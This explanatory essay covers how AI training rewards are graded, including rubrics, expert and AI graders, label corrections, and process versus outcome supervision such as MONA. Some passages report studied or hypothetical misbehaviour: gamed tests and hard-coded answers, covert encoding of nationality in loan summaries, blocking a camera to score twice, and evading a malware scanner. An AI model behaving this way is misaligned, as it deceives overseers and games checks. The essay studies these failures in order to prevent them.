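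But the test covered only criteria that apply to many conversations, of which HealthBench has 34. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on those and more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation, so no constant can convert one grader's scores into the other's. A policy could earn different rewards for the same advice depending on which grader the lab used.

### AI feedback before rubrics

Before HealthBench, Anthropic had already replaced human labels with AI ones in Constitutional AI, a method it published in December 2022 for making a language model less harmful. Interconnects' *Beyond human data* explains that people wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, and a model criticised and revised its own answers to follow them. A model also chose the better of two answers, and Anthropic trained a reward model on those choices instead of people's choices.

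The same constitution has to cover every conversation, so its rules are general. A grader applying a general rule against harmful advice must itself supply the fact that aspirin is dangerous for a baby, whereas a rubric written by a doctor already includes it.

Researchers have since used rubrics as training rewards. For example, Chai and colleagues trained a forecasting agent on an AI grader's scores, which improved its Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147. In most professional work, it is harder to check whether meeting a rubric's criteria leads to better results.

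A grader may also lack the evidence it needs, even with a good rubric. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that search for evidence before deciding. Such a grader might check a dose against current prescribing information, or open a database to see whether an agent really changed a record. The survey compares several of these graders on existing tests and reports uneven gains. Those tests mostly measure whether a grader shares people's preferences, so they may miss the benefit of looking things up.

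### Experts compare finished work

Some professional work is hard to reduce to a list of criteria. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked experts to compare whole pieces of work instead. They collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, who had an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more results, including one from a human professional, without being told who or what had produced them.

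Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which costs $86 at typical wages. Doing the task took a professional 404 minutes, so grading took more than a quarter as long. The team collected nine comparisons per task for each model. If each took 109 minutes, testing one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000, although experts probably graded faster when they saw a task again.

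Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automatic grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, which makes the five-point gap more substantial. The grader also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's own stronger models. A lab that trains a model using a related model as the grader could reward work that scores well only because it resembles the grader's own output.

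The grader couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. For example, it had no internet access, so it couldn't grade a task that required finding music online. The team still recommends human experts for grading.

Even if graders always picked the better result, a reward based only on wins would ignore how bad the losing work was. It would penalise a slightly untidy spreadsheet as much as a dangerous diagnosis. When other experts re-examined the cases in which GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker. They judged about 3% of the failures catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. In 23% of the ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was actually better.

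### Would a client accept it?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried detailed rubrics for freelance projects but often found them insufficient. Especially in design work, a result could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. The team instead asked evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good as a human freelancer's.

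The index contains 240 projects in fields including architecture, animation and game development. They took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours each. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort.

Three people judged each project in the 2025 study, taking an average of 11.4 minutes each. For all 240 projects, that is about 137 hours per agent. Mazeika and colleagues don't report what they paid the evaluators, but the AI work cost $2.34 per project. Judging a project therefore cost more than producing it if the evaluators earned more than about $4 an hour.

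Judging was much quicker than in GDPval, probably because so much of the work was obviously bad. Some agents delivered eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw like that. Mazeika and colleagues expected judging to take longer and evaluators to disagree more as agents improved.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but this is weak evidence of good judgement. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. If they each accepted a random 41.3%, they would agree only 52% of the time, so high agreement would now be much better evidence. The team also audited every acceptance and re-examined a sample of 50 projects, in which it found no good work that the evaluators had rejected.

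The index also leaves out work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation, where the client wants more visitors to a website and finds out only later whether they came. Acceptance on delivery is a demanding form of approval, but it doesn't measure later results, such as how well a building suits its occupants or whether a game sells.

### Fifty minutes to grade a business plan

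*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) used both rubrics and expert graders to test advice for European executives. Forty-seven experts in finance, marketing, business and product development wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements. For a decision about staff in Germany, for instance, the plan might have to include consulting the works council, which represents employees.

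Two experts graded each answer from six models, which took about 50 minutes per answer and more than 4,000 hours in total. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks. A task counted as solved if the answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric covering qualities such as reasoning and clarity.

Experts solved 92.4% of a subset of 33 tasks, but this comparison favours the humans. The same experts had written the questions and checklists, and had revised each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a smaller AI model met no more than 60% of the requirements. This selects for tasks that are hard for AI models.

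The study gives better evidence that specific criteria are useful. When two experts graded the same answer, their checklist scores had a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.29 for their scores on the general rubric. (A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Experts seem to agree more about whether a plan mentions the works council than about whether its reasoning deserves a 3 or a 4.

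Arnal and colleagues also had an AI model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, grade all the answers. It ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, but it exaggerated the differences between them on the general rubric. It gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54, compared with the experts' 4.14, and the weakest model, Mistral Large, 2.72 instead of 3.04.

The AI's rankings of the answers also matched an individual expert's more closely than two experts' rankings matched each other. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as a side effect of the AI's more widely spread scores, but stretching scores doesn't change a ranking, so the spread alone can't explain it. Individual experts may be inconsistent, in which case a steadier grader would match each of them better than they match each other. The AI's grades could still be wrong, because it might overrate well-presented plans, as the experts do, and nobody carried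 out the plans to see which ones worked.

### When graders prefer elaborate answers

Some AI graders favor impressive-sounding writing regardless of its content. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built answers out of true and false statements, so they knew how good each one was. They then padded some of the answers with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the padded one 100% of the time. Across 15 AI graders, this bias was strong in many of the cheap ones and absent in the most capable.

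A lab that trains on millions of attempts has good reason to choose a cheap grader, and its policy could then learn to sound authoritative. An obvious remedy is to estimate the bias from the grader's choices and subtract it. Xu and colleagues show that this is impossible from comparisons alone, however many the lab collects. In their model, the grader responds to:

apparent quality = real quality + bias × elaboration

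Elaboration is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one. Suppose the elaborate answer has an apparent quality of 5 and the plain one 4. The plain answer's real quality is then 4, but the elaborate answer's could be 5, with no bias toward elaboration, or 3, with a bias of 2. Both explanations predict the same choices in every comparison.

A lab can isolate a grader's style bias by showing it the same content in both styles, because any preference between the two versions must then be bias. Without such pairs, the lab has to assume that elaborate answers are no better than plain ones on average. Xu and colleagues used this assumption to correct five of the cheap graders well. The correction raised the share of best answers that Llama-3.1-8B identified from 50% to 82%. But where good answers do tend to be more detailed, the correction removes credit for real quality, so Xu and colleagues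 recommend first checking it on at least ten answers with trusted labels.

### Correcting many AI grades with a few human ones

Trusted labels can also correct a grader's average when nobody knows what its biases are. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse the standard method:

corrected average = average AI grade on all answers + average of (human grade − AI grade) on the labelled answers

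Suppose an AI grader passes 70% of 100,000 answers. People grade a random 500 of them and pass 60%, while the AI passed 72% of the same 500. The AI was 12 points too generous on that sample, so the corrected pass rate is 70 − 12 = 58%. This is slightly lower than the people's 60% because, judging by the AI's grades, the 500 answers were a little better than the rest.

If the AI's grades are poor, this adjustment can add more noise than it removes. Statisticians therefore give the AI's grades a weight, w:

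corrected average = average human grade + w × (average AI grade on all answers − average AI grade on the labelled answers)

A weight of 1 gives the first formula and a weight of 0 ignores the AI. With the best weight and unlimited AI grades, the value of each human label rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between human and AI grades of the same answers. If ρ is 0.7, the AI's grades account for 0.7² = 49% of the variance in the human grades. Only the other 51% has to be covered by human labels, so each label gives as much information as 1 / 0.51 = 1.96 labels would without the AI's grades.

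| Correlation | Value of each human label | Labels needed to match 1,000 without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 98 |

A correlation of 0.7 between an automatic grader and human experts only about halves the human work. GDPval's grader would probably save much less. If both the grader and the experts preferred the AI's work half the time, with no ties, their 66% agreement would mean a correlation of 0.32. Each expert comparison would then give as much information as 1.11 comparisons without the grader, so even millions of automatic grades would save only about a tenth of the experts' time.

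Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get somewhat more accurate estimates from the same labels. They estimate how often the grader catches real failures and how often it fails good answers, and rule out implausible values of both. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. In their experiments, the best version lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. If most of the error is random, the alternative would need about 40% more labels to match that 30% reduction.

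All these methods estimate a policy's average grade, which can help a lab choose between two versions of the policy, but they don't correct the individual rewards used in training. Subtracting 12 points from every attempt's grade, for example, wouldn't change what GRPO learns, because it only compares attempts with each other.

### The factor-of-two limit

The newest models most need grading, and they may be better than any available grader. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

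Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A grader agrees with the human verdict on 90% of the answers, so the model and the grader each make 100 mistakes. How useful the grader is depends on which mistakes it makes:

| Wrong answers the grader catches | Right answers it rejects | Agreement | Value of each human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 1.25 |
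| 100 | 100 | 90% | 1.80 |

The first grader is useless despite its 90% agreement, because it approves everything. The last catches every wrong answer, but half of the answers it rejects are correct. When there are only 100 wrong answers to find, a grader that makes 100 mistakes can't do better than this. If the model and the grader were both 99% accurate, the best possible value would be 1.98.

The proof assumes that grades are pass or fail, although Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the standard correction when the grader gives probabilities. It also assumes that people label a random sample of cases, so choosing the cases deliberately could save more. The correction must be unbiased, so the proof doesn't cover methods like the one by Shen and colleagues. The grader must also agree with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds.

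A stronger grader raises the limit. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, the limit becomes 2/ε. With half as many mistakes, each label could be worth up to 4, and with a tenth as many, up to 20. The actual value can be lower. In the example above, with a grader that makes 50 mistakes, each label would be worth at most 2.7.

In experiments with 2024 models, the value was nearly always below two, even when GPT-4 graded somewhat weaker models. It exceeded two when strong models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

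Rubrics can get around the limit because they can make grading easier than answering. A grader needs less medical knowledge to check whether an answer mentions urgent care than to realise that it should. Graders can then work with fewer labels, but only because experts have already done the work of writing the rubric.

Without such help, a weak grader can give a better policy a lower score. Suppose a grader marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers, of which 84 are right. One policy gets 88 right, including those 84, and a better policy gets 94 right, including the same 84. The grader marks only the extra right answers wrong, because the policies' wrong answers all match its own. The first policy therefore scores 96% and the better one 90%. Training on those scores would push a policy towards the grader's mistakes.

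### Using outcomes as the trusted labels

In HealthBench, GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and EuroExec, experts and AI graders gave all the grades before anyone had acted on the work. As with the AI graders in Nairobi, using the experts' grades to correct the AI's would only make the AI's grades match expert approval more closely.

But the formula also works when the trusted label is an outcome. A clinic could have an AI grader score the notes from every visit and phone only some patients to ask whether they felt better. If the AI's grades correlated at 0.7 with patients' recovery, and the clinic had grades for far more visits than calls, detecting the half-point difference in the first Nairobi study would take about 12,400 answered calls per group instead of 24,400.

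The real correlation is probably much lower, because most patients recover regardless of what is in the notes. If it were 0.1, the AI's grades would save only about 240 of the 24,400 calls.

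## Judging an AI's steps instead of its results

Some researchers think it would be a mistake to train AI on outcomes even if they could be judged instantly and without human work. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post for the research organisation Ought.

People can trust a piece of work because similar work has succeeded before, or because they understand how it is supposed to succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold properly because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. *Outcome supervision* trains an AI on its results, while *process supervision* trains it on whether each step was sensible.

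Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer judging an AI's steps. First, nobody can collect enough outcomes for thirty-year forecasts or government policy, but a person can still judge the next step of the reasoning. Second, it is safer, because rewarding a capable system for results encourages reward hacking. An AI that runs an online shop and earns reward from its profits might hide the button for cancelling subscriptions. If the owner had to approve each change before seeing how it affected profits, the AI could hide the button only if the owner thought that was a good idea in itself.

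Ought concedes in its post that a system trained as a whole for one result will almost always score better on that result than a system built from separately judged parts. Image recognition and language processing both moved to training whole systems. A commenter on the post doubted that developers would resist the pressure to do the same elsewhere. Beam's software training, in which automatic verifiers scored each attempt, suggests that the doubt was reasonable.

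### Right answers from wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on a model's steps with feedback on its final answers, using school arithmetic. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers gave the correct answer, 12, but its working included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

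The DeepMind team trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Some learned from solutions people wrote out in full. Others attempted each problem 96 times and learned from the attempts that ended in the right answer. In the versions below, a reward model also helped choose among 96 attempts at each test problem.

| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
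|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Final answers, through a reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Worked solutions, then final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Worked solutions, then step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers gave similar accuracy and required people to write only a few tokens per question instead of hundreds. But faulty reasoning was about three times as common in the first row as in the last.

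The middle rows weaken the case for step labels. A model that started from worked solutions and then trained on final answers reasoned roughly as well as the one trained on step labels. Even a model whose only worked solutions were five examples in its prompt could get most of the benefit by using a reward model trained only on whether attempts reached the correct answer. That reward model's judgments matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it could recognise a bad step more easily than it could work out the answer.

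They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In arithmetic, a faulty step usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a customer can raise their reported satisfaction. The error rates are also rough. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 22.8% if only one had to.

To get step labels, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which produced 9,856 labels, about six per solution. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then collected about 800,000 step labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), roughly 80 times as many. If each label took ten seconds, the full set would take about 2,200 hours, just over one working year. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that reward models trained on step labels are more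 reliable than those trained on final results.

### Step labels without people

Later projects mostly avoided hand labelling. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes how two of them, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, estimated the quality of steps automatically. The basic idea is to have a model finish the problem many times from a given step and count how often it gets the right answer. If eight of ten attempts succeed after step three but only two of ten after step four, step four probably contains a mistake. A later system, GenPRM, writes out its reasoning before it judges a step. Other researchers have trained step scorers with formal proof-checking tools.

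These scorers have the usual weaknesses of a learned reward. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they often failed on math problems harder than those in the standard sets, and did worse than ordinary language models asked to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on such scores can learn to exploit the scorer's flaws.

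Scoring a step by how often it leads to the right answer also makes the judgment depend on outcomes again. A step can score well even if nobody can see why it works. That may not matter in arithmetic, but the safety argument for judging steps depends on people understanding them.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Scoring steps doesn't by itself stop a policy from scheming across several of them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trace the problem to the quantity that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises:

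ordinary objective = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and γ again sets the weight of later steps. Even if every reward is a person's approval, an agent can gain from an early step that makes later approval easier to win. For example, it might switch off a log in step one so that the reviewer in step five finds nothing wrong.

The team, at Google DeepMind, dropped the later rewards. Its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each step on:

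MONA objective = rᴵ + rᴬ

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but training encourages only the plans whose value the overseer can see.

One experiment simulates a project without good tests, so the policy has to write its own. In the first step it writes ten tests, and an AI grader scores whether they are valid and correct. In the second it writes the program, and the reward is mainly the share of its own tests that the program passes. If the program is supposed to count the even numbers in a list, the policy could write ten correct tests that all use lists with no even numbers, and a program that always returns zero would pass them all.

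In the experiment, the score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose the grader gives varied tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the program passes 60% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. With γ equal to 1, the rewards are:

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Ordinary objective, step one | MONA objective, step one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
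| Varied | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

With the same scores, ordinary training favours the trivial tests and MONA favours the varied ones. The team found the same pattern in its experiment, which it ran ten times with each method. Ordinary training earned more reward, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

The set-up was somewhat artificial. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Filan (2025), in the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, also asked why MONA wouldn't produce trivial tests anyway, since they are correct. Lindner, one of MONA's developers, thought that the grader probably scored thorough tests somewhat higher, although its instructions covered only validity and correctness.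 If it scored both kinds equally, MONA would not train the policy either to seek out trivial tests or to avoid them.

MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. The policy sometimes wrote programs that just listed the expected answer to each test, so the team penalized long programs to discourage this. Lindner argues that the policy has fewer ways to cheat within a single step, which makes cheating easier to detect.

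### Why the overseer shouldn't wait for the result

A second experiment shows what goes wrong when approval depends on results. The policy summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The team had set up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

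With ordinary training, the policy learned to covertly encode the applicant's nationality in the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions were more accurate than was possible without knowing nationality. With MONA, its accuracy was about the best possible without that information.

Farquhar and colleagues then had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used its success as the approval, instead of asking a grader about the summary. The policy went back to hiding nationality in its summaries, even though it was still training one step at a time. Math-Shepherd labels steps in a similar way, and Farquhar's team specifically rules out such labels for MONA.

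This conflicts with the shopping experiments, where chatbots became more honest because customers judged them after the purchase. Farquhar and colleagues regard flattery as a single-step problem that MONA can't solve, but they argue that judging in hindsight could reward longer schemes that make results look good. Hindsight seems better for a shopping chatbot that can't change the product data, but approval in advance looks safer for an agent that can edit the records used to judge its results.

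### Good moves that look like mistakes

An overseer who rejects steps they don't understand will reject some brilliant ones. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37, which at first looked like a blunder to top players. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn.

Filan, who follows computer Go, is less pessimistic. Commentators found the move strange but soon began to see its point. Some other surprising moves by Go programs make sense only after about ten more moves, so an overseer might need to look that far ahead. Lindner adds that judging is easier than inventing, and that he often recognises a good research proposal he would never have thought of.

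There is also a mathematical reason to expect some improvement over the overseer. If the overseer correctly forecasts how well they would finish the task themselves after each possible step, a policy that always picks the step with the best forecast will earn at least as much reward as the overseer would. This is because each of its choices is at least as good as the overseer's own. The proof doesn't show how much better the policy can get. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to find out.

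The guarantee also assumes that the forecasts are right. A policy trained on doctors' approval of when to start vasopressin, for example, would learn their current opinions, including any mistakes. Only patients' outcomes could reveal a better rule that no doctor yet believes. This objection seems more serious than the one about Move 37, because it applies even to ordinary questions that experts haven't settled.

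Filan raises another objection, which he credits to Richard Ngo, that overseers can be fooled by the future they imagine. The most dangerous case is an overseer who knows enough to foresee a good-looking result but not enough to see how the AI would get it. For example, an AI might propose paying an outside firm to increase sales, and the overseer might correctly expect sales to rise without realising that the firm will lie to customers. Approving the plan would reward the deception in advance. Lindner accepts that this can happen, but thinks overseers will more often either miss the promised benefit or see what is wrong with the plan.

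For the AI systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended closer monitoring rather than MONA, but they expect monitoring to become less reliable. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then penalize the agent for setting off the scanner during ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

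### When step scores beat outcome checks

Step scores can also be the more effective reward. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to operate a computer, using tasks from a benchmark called OSWorld. People normally write a script for each task that checks whether the agent succeeded. The team also had a second model judge every step. The combined reward for a step was:

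reward = result + average of three verdicts on the step

A step's score is the attempt's result (1 for success, −1 for failure) plus the average of three verdicts on the step, each 1 or −1. In a failed attempt, a step with two favourable verdicts out of three scores −1 + 1/3 = −0.67, and a step with three unfavourable verdicts scores −2. Training can therefore penalise the worst steps most.

Wang and colleagues then trained the policy with the verdicts alone as its reward. It did better than a policy trained only on the scripts' results. One plausible reason is that the scripts produce one score per attempt, while the step scorer can produce up to 30.

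This supports step scoring as a training method but gives little support to the safety argument. The scorer had learned from results, because its training rewarded verdicts that matched the sign of the combined reward. It was also instructed to consider each step's effect on the final outcome. The policy received a separate score for each step, much as in MONA, but the scores contained information about what had led to success.

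Training the scorer still required the scripts, so people's work moved to the set-up stage. A good scorer could then allow training on new tasks without a script for each one. The trained scorer judged steps correctly 91.3% of the time, according to a stronger model, but its scores predicted final results with only 60.4% accuracy.

### How far ahead to reward

Developers can use both kinds of supervision. Uesato and colleagues suggest supervising outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and supervising the process elsewhere. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a business adviser that considers only decisions people approve in advance, then uses predicted long-term results to choose among those that look equally good. This limits the harm from a flawed prediction, but it also excludes good decisions that people would reject.

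Wang and colleagues varied the balance between the two rewards in a text-based game. The success rate was 48.0% when step scores had a quarter of their usual weight, 54.1% at the usual weight and 53.3% at four times the usual weight. Both rewards were useful, but the mixture that performs best isn't necessarily the safest.

MONA can also count real rewards for a few steps before relying on the overseer's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simple simulated grid, where an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block falling in, so the agent could score twice by blocking the camera's view. Counting rewards further ahead made this cheating more likely, but when the overseer's forecasts were poor, the agent couldn't do the task without it. Better forecasts therefore let the agent do the task while counting rewards over fewer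 steps, which reduces the risk of cheating.

Judging an AI's steps with good foresight can be expensive. Farquhar and colleagues suggest an overseer could consult prediction markets or even commission research projects, and Lindner expects the cost of approval to exceed any savings in computing. A commenter on Ought's post thought limited human supervision might be better used to define the desired outcome more carefully.

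The comparison also depends on how long a result takes. Suppose a project lasts 50 weeks, and judging the finished work takes eight hours. Spending an hour judging each week's progress would take 50 hours, about six times as much work. But the first reward would arrive after one week instead of 50, and the policy could learn from it before the project was over.

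## Tasks that take months and cannot be repeated

If an AI system founded a company and ran it for five years, scoring the result would take very little human work, because the accounts would show whether it made money. But training would get no reward until the five years were over. By then the market would have changed, so nobody could run the same company again with different decisions. Rewarding each week's progress instead would require a reviewer to predict whether that progress would help the company make money.

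### Why training needs retries

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that a training task needs a checkable result and must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature, but can't do the same with the 1948 Senate race in Texas. Court cases, financial markets and new companies can't be copied either. Their results can take months or years, and nobody can rerun them with small changes to find out which action worked.

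GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, so a single attempt provides no training signal. A developer could instead compare attempts at running different companies, but a badly run bakery in a boom might then score higher than a well-run one in a recession.

Identical retries aren't strictly necessary, though. Medical trials compare groups of different patients and rely on large numbers to even out the differences. A lab could do the same with companies, but by the formula used for the clinic patients, it would need about 2,300 per group to detect a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%. At $10,000 per company, the trial would cost $46 million and compare only two fixed policies.

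Patel's examples also differ in how much feedback is available. A trader can get thousands of results a day, and a developer can test strategies for small trades against old price records. A Senate seat normally comes up for election every six years.

### Has computer use been slow?

Patel's main evidence is that models were improving much more slowly at computer use than at coding and mathematics. Computer use means operating ordinary software through a screen, mouse and keyboard, and the results are usually easy to check, such as whether an item was ordered. But Amazon would block a thousand agents that practised on its checkout page, and building replicas of websites takes a lot of work. Patel mentions other possible causes of the slow progress, such as a shortage of good training data that combines text with images.

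By the time he wrote this, models had passed people on OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of how often a model completes tasks on a desktop computer. People score 72.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75% in March 2026, according to Future Humanism (2026). In a June comparison by R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 85.0% on this test and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test. By August, the best agent had reached 90.2% on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

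Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. According to OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model often worked "at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). But the OSWorld 2.0 scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. On Steel.dev's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 has 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% under strict scoring, in a run for which Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading.

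Computer use therefore still seems to be behind mathematics, where Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test. It isn't clearly behind coding, because Astra scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done by typing commands. Because the tests differ in difficulty, we can't tell from the scores which skill improved faster.

Later evidence supports Patel's explanation better than his example. He predicted that computer use would improve rapidly once models could build accurate replicas of applications themselves. The progress since June fits that prediction, although it doesn't establish that replicas were the cause. Replicas are much less useful for training an AI to run a company, because the developer would have to replicate the customers as well as the software.

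### How little one result teaches

Information theory measures information in *bits*. One bit is what someone learns from the result of a fair coin toss. If a company has a probability p of succeeding, its result carries on average:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is at most one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. It is far less when success is rare.

| Chance of success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits |
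|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

If 1 company in 100 succeeds, a success is informative because it is unlikely, but the algorithm learns almost nothing from each of the 99 failures.

The result also doesn't show which decisions mattered. Suppose the policy makes 4,000 decisions and exactly one determines whether the company succeeds. Identifying that decision takes about 12 bits (log₂ 4,000). Each company's result provides at most 0.08 bits, so it would take at least 150 companies. In practice it would take many more, because success depends on luck and on combinations of decisions. A simple algorithm gives every decision credit for the final result, so one success would reinforce a pointless logo change as much as a good choice of product.

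This limit applies only to the yes-or-no result. A failed company also leaves sales figures, complaints and emails from customers who went elsewhere, and a person who reads them may learn a great deal from a single failure. Most proposals for training on long tasks are attempts to use some of this information.

### Very long episodes

In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Lambert was doubtful about simply making episodes longer. When he wrote it, OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, was new, and models typically wrote 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer when training on mathematics or code. The tasks people hoped to train on next would take 1 million to 100 million tokens.

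Lambert expected credit assignment and reward hacking to become harder problems as attempts get longer, because the algorithm can change more intermediate steps in ways that developers might not notice. Harder tasks also allow fewer parallel attempts. He thought OpenAI had probably trained Deep Research on the smaller tasks that make up a long project, then relied on prompting and a longer running time to combine them.

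Lambert himself gives a good precedent for the opposing view. Researchers once thought that training on mathematics would need a score for each step, but simpler methods prevailed. Training episodes have also grown longer since he wrote, and Cursor's attempts for Composer 2.5 could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. But a model can attempt a mathematics problem as often as its developers like, so the mathematics precedent is weaker evidence about companies.

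Labs may not need to train on companies. According to Patel, they are betting that a model that practises on millions of checkable tasks will learn general skills, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress when the goal is unclear. It could then learn about a particular business from the documents and messages in its *context*, the text it can read while working.

Patel doubts that these skills will carry over far enough. He cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into this, and he probably is, because handling a longer text is a different problem from pursuing a goal for longer.

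Models now do some very long tasks well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. But a proof checker can catch errors throughout such a job, while a founder may not discover for a year that nobody wants the product. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. Whether or not it made money, a single business couldn't show whether models are good at starting them.

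### Rewards from measured signals

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), propose that agents learn from continuous streams of experience lasting months or years. They object to rewards based on approval, which they call "human prejudgement", because an agent trained on them can't discover strategies that the judges undervalue. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened. A health assistant's reward could depend on resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. People's reports can be grounded too, if they describe a result the person experienced, such as how a cake tasted, rather than an expert's guess from the recipe.

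A single signal would rarely capture everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that selects and combines several. A simple version would be:

reward = w₁ × signal 1 + w₂ × signal 2 + w₃ × signal 3

The weights, w, depend on the user's goal, and the system adjusts them when the user says how satisfied they are. For a company, the signals might be weekly sales, refunds and staff departures, with negative weights on the last two. If the owner complained that good people were leaving, the system would make the weight on departures more negative. An owner who gave feedback once a week would provide 52 judgements a year, while the company's records could provide thousands of rewards.

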